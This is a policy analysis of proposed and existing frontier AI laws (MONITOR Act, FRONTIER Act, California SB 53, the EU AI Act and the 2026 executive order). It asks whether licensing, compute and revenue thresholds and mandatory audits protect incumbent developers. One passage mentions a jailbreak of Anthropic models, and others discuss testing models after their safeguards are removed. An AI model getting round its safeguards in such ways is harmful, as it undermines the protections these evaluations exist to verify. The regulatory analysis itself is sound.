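Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, promising oversight of "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call the bill a full licensing regime. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the system, and independent verification organisations would do the evaluations. The bill would not override stronger state laws, so a company with federal approval might still have further duties in California or Illinois.

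Hashim and colleagues' outline doesn't specify which developers need approval, what standard they must meet, how long the regulator may take or how a company can appeal. Most of the effect on newcomers depends on these details. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was about three months behind the best closed model. If the regulator had to decide within 30 days, the model would be at most four months behind in the American market, even if the leaders were approved instantly. If reviews could take a year, Moonshot would have little reason to apply.

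The standard could exclude some challengers altogether if it mirrored existing industry practice, as CSIS found the state laws do. The best-known companies run their models on their own servers, so they can watch for misuse, close a customer's account and withdraw a model. If approval depended on those powers, no open-weight model could qualify, however harmless it was. A fairer standard would be based on how much damage a model could do after someone had removed its safeguards, so that harmless open-weight models would pass and dangerous ones would still fail.

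All three of the main proposals in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model. So would a draft from Senate negotiators reported in September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If an agency is too short of staff to act, a company can still release its model under a power to block, but not under a licensing rule that requires approval first. An understaffed licensing office could therefore protect the leaders even if it never refused an application.

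### The June 2026 order and the reviews that followed

The federal government already reviews some models before release, although no statute requires it. President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, according to TechTarget.

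Trump's AI cybersecurity order expressly states that it does not create a licence or any right that a court could enforce. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up a process for reviewing models before release. TechTarget adds that companies with government contracts may in practice have to take part.

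Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. Five Democratic senators describe the episode in a letter published in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department cited a security concern that officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut down both models for everyone. After private negotiations, the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

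Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited access to its new GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. Officials approved individual users, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article quotes Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, who calls the arrangement "soft compliance" because a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a threat to national security.

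The administration finished the framework in August and showed it to more than ten large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, at a closed meeting on 4 August. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported the day before that officials would not say what the framework contained or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Groups on the left and right called for the framework to be published.

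A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and release date around them. A startup that hasn't can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it can't design the model to stay below a limit it doesn't know. Some of the secrecy makes sense, since a published hacking test would help developers train their models to pass it and perhaps help hackers too. That is a reason to keep the test questions secret, but not the timetable, the names of the responsible officials or the procedure for objecting.

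The framework also helps some challengers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that it would exempt open models, so the leaders' cheapest competitors would face no review. The exemption helps competition but is hard to defend on safety grounds. Open models are the only type the framework exempts, yet the case for approval before release is strongest for highly capable open-weight models. Anthropic took its models offline within hours, but nobody can recall weights that strangers have already downloaded.

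### Would a statute protect the leaders less?

The known interventions in June hurt leading companies. Most of Anthropic's customers lost access to its best models for up to 18 days, while the share price of a Chinese competitor roughly doubled, according to the senators. So the informal system was not a favour to Anthropic or OpenAI. But those companies could get a meeting with the Commerce Department, and they had other models to sell in the meantime. A startup with a single model could have run out of money while waiting for a response.

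The senators asked the administration for protections that a good statute would contain, including public standards, notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, time limits and an appeal. They also asked for consistent treatment of developers with comparable models. These protections would help a newcomer more than a leader, because a leader can partly make up for their absence with lawyers and contacts. American administrative law normally lets a company ask a court to overturn an arbitrary refusal or to order an agency to make a decision it has unreasonably delayed. Export-control law, on which the June directive relied, largely excludes this kind of review.

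Licensing can still protect incumbents when it follows formal procedures. The CAB worked under a statute, held hearings and answered to the courts, yet it kept out every new trunk airline. Its procedures helped the established airlines, which could keep a case going for years. Continental won in court, but by then it had lost eight years. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so rivals can soon match a model that is held up in review. A right to appeal therefore does little for an AI company unless a decision comes within weeks.

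Deadlines can also make reviews less thorough. In 1992 drug companies agreed to pay fees for more FDA reviewers, and the agency accepted target dates in return. The typical review of a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. Carpenter and colleagues later found that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems than others, though FDA staff disputed this result. If it is right, officials under time pressure approved some drugs that they should have examined for longer.

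A legislature also has to specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed framework under which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the evaluation was not finished in time. The institute concluded that the requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. If the law instead refused any application not decided by the deadline, a staff shortage could keep newcomers out. A law could reduce both problems by automatically approving models that pass an early screening test and allowing extra time for those that fail, provided the test was reliable.

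The informal system looks bad on the first question of the lockup test, which is who shaped the rule. Large companies discussed the framework with officials while most open-source developers were left out, and in December the administration agreed its safety deadlines with six large companies, as Stan reports. The record is thinner for the MONITOR Act. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation". Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block risky models, according to 高, whereas Google prefers voluntary audits, and Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open models. The leaders are too divided to take a common position, but nobody is required to consult startups.

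The informal system has so far burdened mainly the leading companies. A release licence would probably shift more of that burden to newcomers, because they have shorter track records and less money to sustain them while they wait. The burden matches the danger fairly well where officials test what a closed model can do, but badly where they exempt open models without testing them. A licence that applied to both open and closed models, based on their tested abilities, would match burden to danger better. It would also exclude more challengers, which is acceptable only if the tests are sound.

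A rule that excludes fewer companies is easiest to imagine for closed models. The government could test them for a fixed period before release, allow their sale unless it found a serious danger, and order them off the market if one appeared later. Events in June showed that a company can obey such an order within hours. Withdrawing a model would not undo an earlier attack, and *Certified Safe* would object that a model can be stolen or misused before release, but a full licence for release doesn't prevent that either. For the most capable open-weight models, no lighter rule protects the public as well as prior approval, so governments should accept that some of the leaders' cheapest competitors will have to wait.

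The two systems differ most in how outsiders can get them changed. A president can withdraw an executive order in a day, but a company shut out by it has no right to a hearing and may not know the reason. Under a statute, the company could go to court over its own case but could not easily get the statute repealed. The airlines' critics had good evidence against the CAB by the mid-1960s, when the lawyer Michael Levine published a study of California's lower fares, but Congress took another thirteen years to act.

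## Whom do compute and revenue thresholds burden?

The easiest way for legislators to spare newcomers the cost of a safety rule is to apply it only above a threshold. Most AI safety laws base that threshold on the amount of computing used to train a model, and some add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. Thresholds usually favour challengers over leaders. But legislators know roughly where each company stands when they choose the numbers, and a threshold that exempts newcomers this year may cover them in three years.

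### How to count training compute

Developers estimate training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model, with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

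Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The compute is 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above California's threshold of 10²⁶. With 30 trillion tokens, the compute would be 9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the threshold.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only those. DeepSeek's V3, one of the best open-weight models of its day, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of California's threshold.

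A well-funded startup could pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the past few years, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that speed and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million and 10²⁵ cost about $14 million. These figures exclude failed experiments, data and salaries.

### The thresholds in the statutes

CSIS sees a consensus forming that frontier developers should publish safety frameworks, which are written plans for managing severe risks. Legislators still disagree about which developers to cover.

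| Law | Training compute | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | None |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million a year |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties above $500 million a year |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Heavier duties for large developers |

In California, every developer above the compute threshold must publish a report when it releases a frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework. New York's legislature originally aimed its bill at developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this test with California's revenue test in the final law, which takes effect in January 2027. The change reduced the duties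 of any well-funded company with little revenue, however powerful its models.

The EU's threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a model above it poses a "systemic risk" and requires the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Many startups can raise $14 million, and Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above this threshold by mid-2025. However, a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can move the threshold in either direction or designate a dangerous model below it.

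The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also limit the burden on companies that modify somebody else's model. Such a company takes on a developer's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, that threshold is 4 × 10²⁵. A startup that uses 10²² operations to adapt the model for hospitals is far below it.

California's definition has no such margin. It adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run, but doesn't specify whether a company that modifies another company's model must count the original developer's compute. On a strict reading, the hospital startup has trained a frontier model. Regulators may never read the law that way, but a startup that depends on open weights still has to pay a lawyer for advice on whether the law applies to it.

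### How a threshold can still protect the leaders

A threshold makes costs jump. Suppose the heavier duties in California cost $5 million a year, and a company otherwise keeps 20% of its revenue as profit. With revenue of $499 million, it avoids those duties and makes about $100 million. With $501 million, it makes about $95 million, and its revenue has to reach roughly $524 million before its profit recovers. Some companies respond to such jumps by staying small. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that unusually many French companies stop at 49 employees, because many labour rules start at 50. AI companies are less likely to do this, since one that doubles its revenue every year would get from $499 million to $524 million in under a month.

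The leaders may also have already paid for compliance, if the law requires what they were doing anyway. The next company to cross the threshold has to write a safety framework, hire people to carry it out and keep records that will satisfy the state, though this is still a smaller obstacle than waiting for a licence.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers more companies. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, 10²⁶ operations will cost about $35 million in five years instead of $140 million. By then the leaders will train with far more, and the companies newly crossing the threshold will be followers and university spin-offs. A rule that legislators wrote for the frontier would then also cover the middle of the industry. A revenue test is worth having because it delays coverage for companies with few customers.

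Legislators can also set a threshold just above a favoured company or just below its rival. New York's election law shows how well this can work. A party used to keep its place on the ballot if it won 50,000 votes for governor, and in 2018 the Greens won about 104,000 and the Libertarians about 95,000. In 2020 the state raised the requirement to 130,000 votes or 2% of the total, whichever was greater, and applied it to presidential elections too. Both parties lost their places that year. Similarly, two leading AI companies with revenue of $40 billion could agree to a burdensome duty for every company with revenue above $1 billion when their only serious challenger earned $1.2 billion, and it would look like a rule for large companies.

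### The tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal thresholds are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft largely matched the state laws' definitions but added a revenue test for even the basic category of frontier developer. A laboratory with billions from investors but no revenue would therefore have had no obligations under the draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 analysis from the Canary Institute, calls this the "Ilya loophole" after Ilya Sutskever, whose company, Safe Superintelligence, was worth $32 billion.

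The July bill removed the revenue test from the basic category and added two tiers above it. A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each model it releases, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
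| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, have compliance audited every year, register, and report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Pay a licensed outside organisation to assess its safety continuously |

Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill covers only a "handful of companies" and not startups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. He was right about the top tier, which the Canary Institute estimates at roughly five companies. But a startup that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model would still be a frontier developer.

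A company that has trained such a model, and that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $40 million over the past 36 months, would stay in the basic tier. Its spending is twice the large tier's threshold, but its revenue is $10 million too low. It would have to publish a report when it releases a model, but it would need no safety framework or audit. The Canary Institute's analysis describes transparency duties as starting on the day a developer crosses the compute threshold, but the bill ties the report to release. A laboratory that used its model only internally would therefore owe the government little beyond incident reports.

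Revenue is a poor measure of what this company can afford. If an annual audit cost $5 million, three audits would take 37.5% of its revenue but only 0.75% of what it spent on AI. Revenue is also a poor measure of danger, because a developer that gives away a dangerous model's weights may earn almost nothing from it. The revenue test therefore helps open-weight developers but reduces safety somewhat.

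A company that spent $9 billion and had $20 billion in revenue would have four times the revenue that the top tier requires, but it would not need continuous outside assessment because it misses the spending test by $1 billion. A rival that spent $11 billion and had $6 billion in revenue would need it, despite having less than a third of the revenue and being much less likely to make a profit.

The safety argument for this result is that the rival's extra spending may have bought a more capable model. But if the top tier exists because of danger, its revenue test has little purpose, because a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford an assessor whatever it earns. Spending alone would be a better test for that tier, and revenue could decide who gets help with the fees.

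The spending test also has weaknesses. It counts money spent on security and evaluation, so a company that has spent $9.95 billion could push itself into the top tier by spending another $50 million on safety tests. It does not clearly count the cost of answering customers' questions, and a company that uses the same chips for training and for answering customers has some freedom in how it divides the cost. The bill does require companies to include their affiliates' revenue and spending, which stops a large company from avoiding the thresholds by running a frontier laboratory as a small subsidiary. It also prevents companies from reducing the total by spreading the cost of chips over several years.

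The deadlines slightly favour today's leaders. A company that is already large when the bill becomes law gets a year to publish its framework and arrange an audit, while one that becomes large three years later gets 90 days. The newcomer can anticipate crossing the threshold, because the threshold applies to a 36-month total that the company recalculates every month, but Congress could give everyone a year. The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rules is also the same for a startup as for Google, at $1 million a day for each violation, although a court could impose less.

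### A threshold that can only rise

The July bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could raise any of these thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, the Under Secretary would have to decide whether an increase was justified and publish the reasons. Each threshold is supposed to cover the developers and models that present catastrophic risk and no others, taking into account better algorithms, cheaper training and inflation.

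Those instructions are hard to follow because the Under Secretary can raise the threshold but not lower it. Cheaper training brings in followers whose models are well behind the frontier, and raising the threshold exempts them again. But better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a dangerous ability. If that amount halves every eight months, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer could match the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations using less than 10²⁶ after about two months. After two years it would need 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold but far below the American one.

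According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This emergency power applies to all three tiers, but not to models below the compute threshold. If the Under Secretary raised that threshold to 10²⁷, the Act would no longer cover models between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power on them.

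A power only to raise thresholds is more likely to lead to capture than to entrenchment. Each increase in the revenue or spending thresholds would usually exempt challengers before the very largest companies. But the industry as a whole could press for one increase after another, and officials could not reverse a mistaken increase without Congress. The Canary Institute instead wants officials to be able to lower the compute threshold but not raise it. That would cover dangerous models that are cheap to train, but also more and more harmless ones from small developers. It makes more sense to let officials move the threshold both ways, as the European Commission can.

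Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November, with the bill's text to follow, Targeted News Service reported. Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan is still talking to him. The main change for thresholds is that the new bill would leave stronger state laws in place, so companies would face state and federal thresholds at once. The July bill would have displaced the main state frontier laws.

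If the new version keeps the July tiers, state law would correct some of the favourable treatment that the July bill gave to a rich company with modest AI spending, and would change little for the poorer company. The company with $20 billion in revenue over three years is well above California's and New York's revenue thresholds, and Illinois could still require outside evaluation even though the company falls outside the federal top tier. The company with $40 million would probably have to give the states little more than basic reports.

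### What training compute leaves out

Compute thresholds date from a time when developers improved models mainly by training larger ones on more text. Developers now rely much more on post-training, the later stages of training that include reinforcement learning. California's law and the FRONTIER Act both count post-training compute, so developers who keep accurate totals can't avoid the thresholds by shifting compute to those stages. The harder problem is that the same amount of compute can produce very different abilities. Training on a thousand well-chosen virology problems may make a model more dangerous than training on a trillion tokens of ordinary text.

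None of these thresholds counts inference compute, the computation a model does to answer a question. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 10¹² operations per token for a model with 500 billion parameters. A developer can often get better answers by letting a model reason for 100 times as many tokens, which takes about 100 times the compute per answer. A model just below a threshold may then outperform one above it. This gap in the law mostly helps companies that own many chips, including some of the current leaders, because they have the compute to let their models reason for longer.

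Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a 500-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens, and its developer uses them to train a model a tenth of its size. Generating the text takes about 10²⁵ operations, and training the small model takes 3 × 10²⁴. The European Commission's guidelines count the compute used to produce synthetic training data, so the small model's total is 1.3 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the EU's threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later modifications, so it would probably count only 3 × 10²⁴. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 addressed this problem by covering a distilled copy of a frontier model if the copy cost more than $5 million to train.

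These objections show that compute is a poor measure of danger, but it may still be a good filter. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a startup far below the threshold knows that the law doesn't apply. If legislators relied only on tests of what a model can do, every startup would have to run the tests to learn whether it was covered, and the leaders could do this most easily. Legislators can reasonably use compute to decide whom to examine first, provided officials can also act on a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

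### Regulating large companies instead of models

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that governments regulate large frontier AI developers instead of particular models. A law would apply to a company based on its size, measured for example by its annual spending on AI research and development. Regulators would then look at how the whole company handles risk, including its security, internal use of models and decisions about what to release.

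The proposal copes well with changes in technology. A company that moves its budget from training to inference stays covered, and nobody has to decide whether a modified model is new. It also fits many of the risks, because they depend on the company more than on the model. Poor security, for example, exposes any of a company's models to theft. For newcomers, a high spending threshold is clearer than a compute threshold, and it would not cover a startup that adapts an open-weight model.

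California's law and the FRONTIER Act partly do this by placing the heavier duties on companies above a certain size. Both also keep the compute threshold, so a large company that trains no frontier models is not covered. Without that threshold, a bank that spent $1 billion on fraud detection could be subject to rules for preventing biological weapons, unless the law defined the relevant spending narrowly.

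The main weakness of a law based only on company size is that it would miss small companies with dangerous models. Followers that train as cheaply as DeepSeek did would be exempt for as long as they stayed small. This would help competition but harm safety, and no spending threshold avoids that tradeoff. Legislators could cover large companies by default and add any developer, whatever its size, whose model showed a specific dangerous ability. A small developer's duties could then be limited to that danger, without the reports and committees that suit a company with thousands of employees.

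### Thresholds under the lockup test

Leading companies helped shape these thresholds, but not always in their own favour. Anthropic proposed an early version of California's revenue exemption, though its own revenue was far too high to qualify. Outside criticism may also have influenced the federal bill. The Canary Institute's analyst had complained about the loophole for companies without revenue before the July bill closed it, but the sponsors may well have noticed it themselves.

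The American laws distribute the burden well. They place most duties on companies that can easily pay, and none on a company that trains its models with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's threshold is harder on challengers because it is lower and ignores revenue. The FRONTIER Act gives later arrivals a shorter deadline, a small disadvantage that Congress could remove without reducing safety.

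The thresholds are much worse at matching burden to danger. A company with $9 billion of AI spending escapes the top tier, a laboratory with $2 billion escapes the middle one, and an efficient follower whose model can attack computer networks may escape the law entirely. These gaps mostly favour challengers, so they aren't lockups, but they may lead to one. If an exempt company's model caused a disaster, legislators would probably respond quickly and harshly, and the leaders would be best placed to survive the new rules.

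Some changes would help newcomers with almost no loss of public safety. Adopting the EU's one-third rule would protect American startups that make small changes to open-weight models, as long as the original developer remained responsible for the original model. Congress could also phase in the heavier duties as revenue rises instead of imposing them all at $50 million. Extending the rules to small developers of dangerous models, by contrast, would make the public safer but entry harder, so legislators have to weigh safety against ease of entry.

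Under the FRONTIER Act, outsiders would find it easier to get the federal thresholds raised than lowered. The Under Secretary would have to follow the ordinary procedure for federal regulations, which lets anyone comment on a proposal and petition for a new rule. A startup just above a threshold could therefore ask for an increase. A researcher with evidence that models below 10²⁶ operations had become dangerous could also petition, but the Under Secretary could not grant the request, because only Congress could lower the threshold.

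## Do mandatory evaluations cost newcomers more than leaders?

Once a developer crosses a threshold, it may have to pay outsiders to test its models or audit its safety practices. The cost depends mainly on how many models it has and how dangerous they might be, and much less on how many customers it serves. A small company with one powerful model can therefore pay nearly as much as a large company.

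### How a leader can gain from a costly rule

In "Raising Rivals' Costs" (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained why a company might welcome a rule that costs it money. The company gains if the rule hurts its rivals enough to let it raise its price by more than its own costs rose. Their examples include American coal mining, where small mine owners accused the large companies and the miners' union of agreeing on high wages for the whole industry. High wages hurt the small mines most because they relied on labour, while the large mines used machines.

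Suppose a leading AI company handles 20 billion tasks a year at $1 each, and a newcomer handles 100 million at the same price. A law requires evaluations that cost each company $20 million a year. The leader pays 0.1% of its $20 billion revenue, or a tenth of a cent per task. The newcomer pays 20% of its $100 million revenue, or 20 cents per task. If the newcomer closes and the leader can charge two-tenths of a cent more per task without losing sales, the leader takes in another $40 million a year, which is $20 million more than its evaluations cost.

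A flat yearly evaluation cost helps the leader only if it drives the newcomer out or discourages it from entering. The cost is the same however many tasks a company handles, so it doesn't change the most profitable price. High wages, by contrast, make every extra tonne of coal more expensive, so they push up a small mine's price even if it stays open. Losing a small newcomer wouldn't let the leader charge more if other leaders still competed for the same customers. The risk of higher prices is greater when the company that leaves is a fast follower whose cheap models hold down everyone's prices.

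Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would reverse the result, because the leader would still pay $20 million and the newcomer would pay nothing. A company that has just passed $500 million would then pay the largest share of its revenue, 4%. The FRONTIER Act would require continuous outside assessment only for companies in its top tier. Those companies have annual revenue of at least about $1.7 billion, so $20 million would be at most 1.2% of their revenue.

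### What happened under Europe's privacy law

The best evidence from another field concerns the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018 and has few exemptions for small companies. In "Privacy and Market Concentration" (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' vendor use for EU visitors fell by 15%. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

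By the end of 2018 the overall changes had disappeared, though concentration remained higher among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely. The study counts how many websites used each vendor, which is a rough guide to revenue. It also doesn't isolate the effect of compliance costs. A website can get into trouble if a vendor mishandles its visitors' data, so it had a reason to drop vendors it didn't know well, regardless of what compliance cost those vendors.

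Exempting startups from mandatory evaluations might put them at a disadvantage with cautious customers. A hospital, for example, may prefer a leader's model that comes with an official audit to a startup's model that has none. Exempt companies would need an affordable way to volunteer for the same evaluation.

Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied a market with far more small producers in "GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" (2022), which covers 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left had few users, so the missing new apps may matter more. Nobody can tell in advance which apps will become popular, so halving the number of new ones probably prevents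 some successes. The researchers used an economic model of the market to estimate that the law would reduce the long-run benefit to users by about a third.

That estimate leaves out the value of better privacy, and it depends on the model's assumptions about apps that nobody made. The study also lacks a good comparison group, since developers sell most apps worldwide and Google changed its rules over the same years. More basically, a modest legal cost can decide whether a hobbyist publishes an app, but it will rarely decide whether investors pay for a $140 million training run for a frontier model. The GDPR's history is a better warning against extending evaluation duties to the thousands of startups that adapt other companies' models.

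Published cost estimates for AI laws mostly concern such ordinary products. The AI Act requires a quality management system for high-risk products such as hiring software. A study for the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment estimated that such a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, calculated from the study that a business with revenue of €10 million could spend up to €400,000 on one high-risk system. That is 4% of the business's revenue, but it would be only 0.004% for a company with revenue of €10 billion. The study's researchers objected to the think tank's calculation, saying that many companies already have most of what the law requires. These figures are little help in estimating the cost of testing whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon.

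### Who writes the tests

A leader can also gain an advantage by deciding what counts as a proper test. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, requires large developers to explain how their safety frameworks incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches and best practices, and it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" methods. The leaders have done most of the testing to date, so a practice is most likely to be widely accepted if they already use it.

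Suppose three leaders each test for biological risk by having 200 volunteers attempt laboratory tasks with a model's help, costing each leader $5 million. A follower develops an automated test that predicts the same results for $100,000. Until auditors accept the automated test, the follower has to pay for the volunteer test, which the leaders have already built. Auditors may be right to wait for evidence that the cheaper test works, but the leaders have no reason to help produce that evidence.

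The bill gives the Under Secretary of Commerce some control over this. The Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and would then review them every year. Six months is little time to write standards from scratch, and copying the leaders' published frameworks would be the quickest way to meet the deadline.

Many of the tests have also yet to be developed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the most important requirements in one proposed federal framework, including its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. Whoever creates those methods will greatly influence later law.

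Six leading companies have a voluntary accord with the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force). By 31 December 2026, each is to hire external auditors, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical controls. Each also aims to have an independent board committee meet by the end of January to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

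Only six very large companies have promised audits, so the promise costs newcomers nothing directly. But all six have to find auditors within four weeks, and few people are qualified. An auditor hired in that rush will probably agree on its methods with the company paying for the work. If Congress later requires audits that follow generally accepted methods, those contracts may be the main precedent.

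A shortage of auditors would hurt newcomers more once they had to be audited too. If qualified organisations can complete 12 audits a year and 15 companies need one, the companies that can pay most will go first. The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by delaying its continuous assessments until a year after the government has licensed an organisation with room for a client. But a company that enters the top tier later would get only 90 days to hire a licensed organisation, even if all of them are busy.

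### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a developer for work has a reason to go easy on it. The Federation of American Scientists objects to this arrangement in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), noting that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The FRONTIER Act would bar a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbid payment that depends on the audit's results. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress with a similar rule on pay, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

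Such a rule removes the most direct incentive to write a lenient report, but auditors still hope to be hired again. An auditor that earns a fixed $5 million whatever it finds knows that it may lose next year's $5 million if its report is harsh.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat made pollution audits more accurate by changing how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of nearly 500 plants. For those plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors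 in the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then polluted less.

The researchers changed several things together, so it's unclear from the experiment how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Smoke is also easier to check than AI, because an inspector can measure a chimney again, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would help a terrorist. The result still supports the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Fees based on revenue would also keep the cost from falling hardest on small companies. However, the federation's fee scheme is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out.

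It can be hard to find auditors who are both independent and competent, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often learned it at frontier companies. A strict ban on industry ties could leave nobody qualified, while a loose one could fill the auditing firms with the leaders' former staff. Newcomers have particular reason to worry about an auditor's ties, because the auditor has to see their unreleased work and may also be working for their largest rival.

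### Tests that open-weight developers cannot pass

A test would be most exclusionary if a whole type of developer could not pass it. The FRONTIER Act's assessors would examine how well a company monitors risks and fixes the problems it finds. Developers of open-weight models cannot do this for copies of their models. A fixed checklist could therefore shut out harmless open models along with dangerous ones, as a release licence could.

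The lower mark is fair for a model that could help someone build a weapon. An evaluator can find out whether a model is harmless by removing its safeguards, training it further on dangerous material and measuring what it can then do.

Developers can also make their models more likely to pass such a test. In "Deep Ignorance" (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from the data used to train small language models. The models then resisted learning the missing information during 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, and larger models may be better at inferring the missing information. An open-weight developer should still get credit for a protection that survives release, but a checklist designed for closed models might give it none.

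### Three ways to organise evaluations

Two quite different designs before Congress both aim to have an outsider check a leading company's safety claims. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), first circulated in 2019, proposes a third, and the idea of licensed private assessors largely derives from it. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

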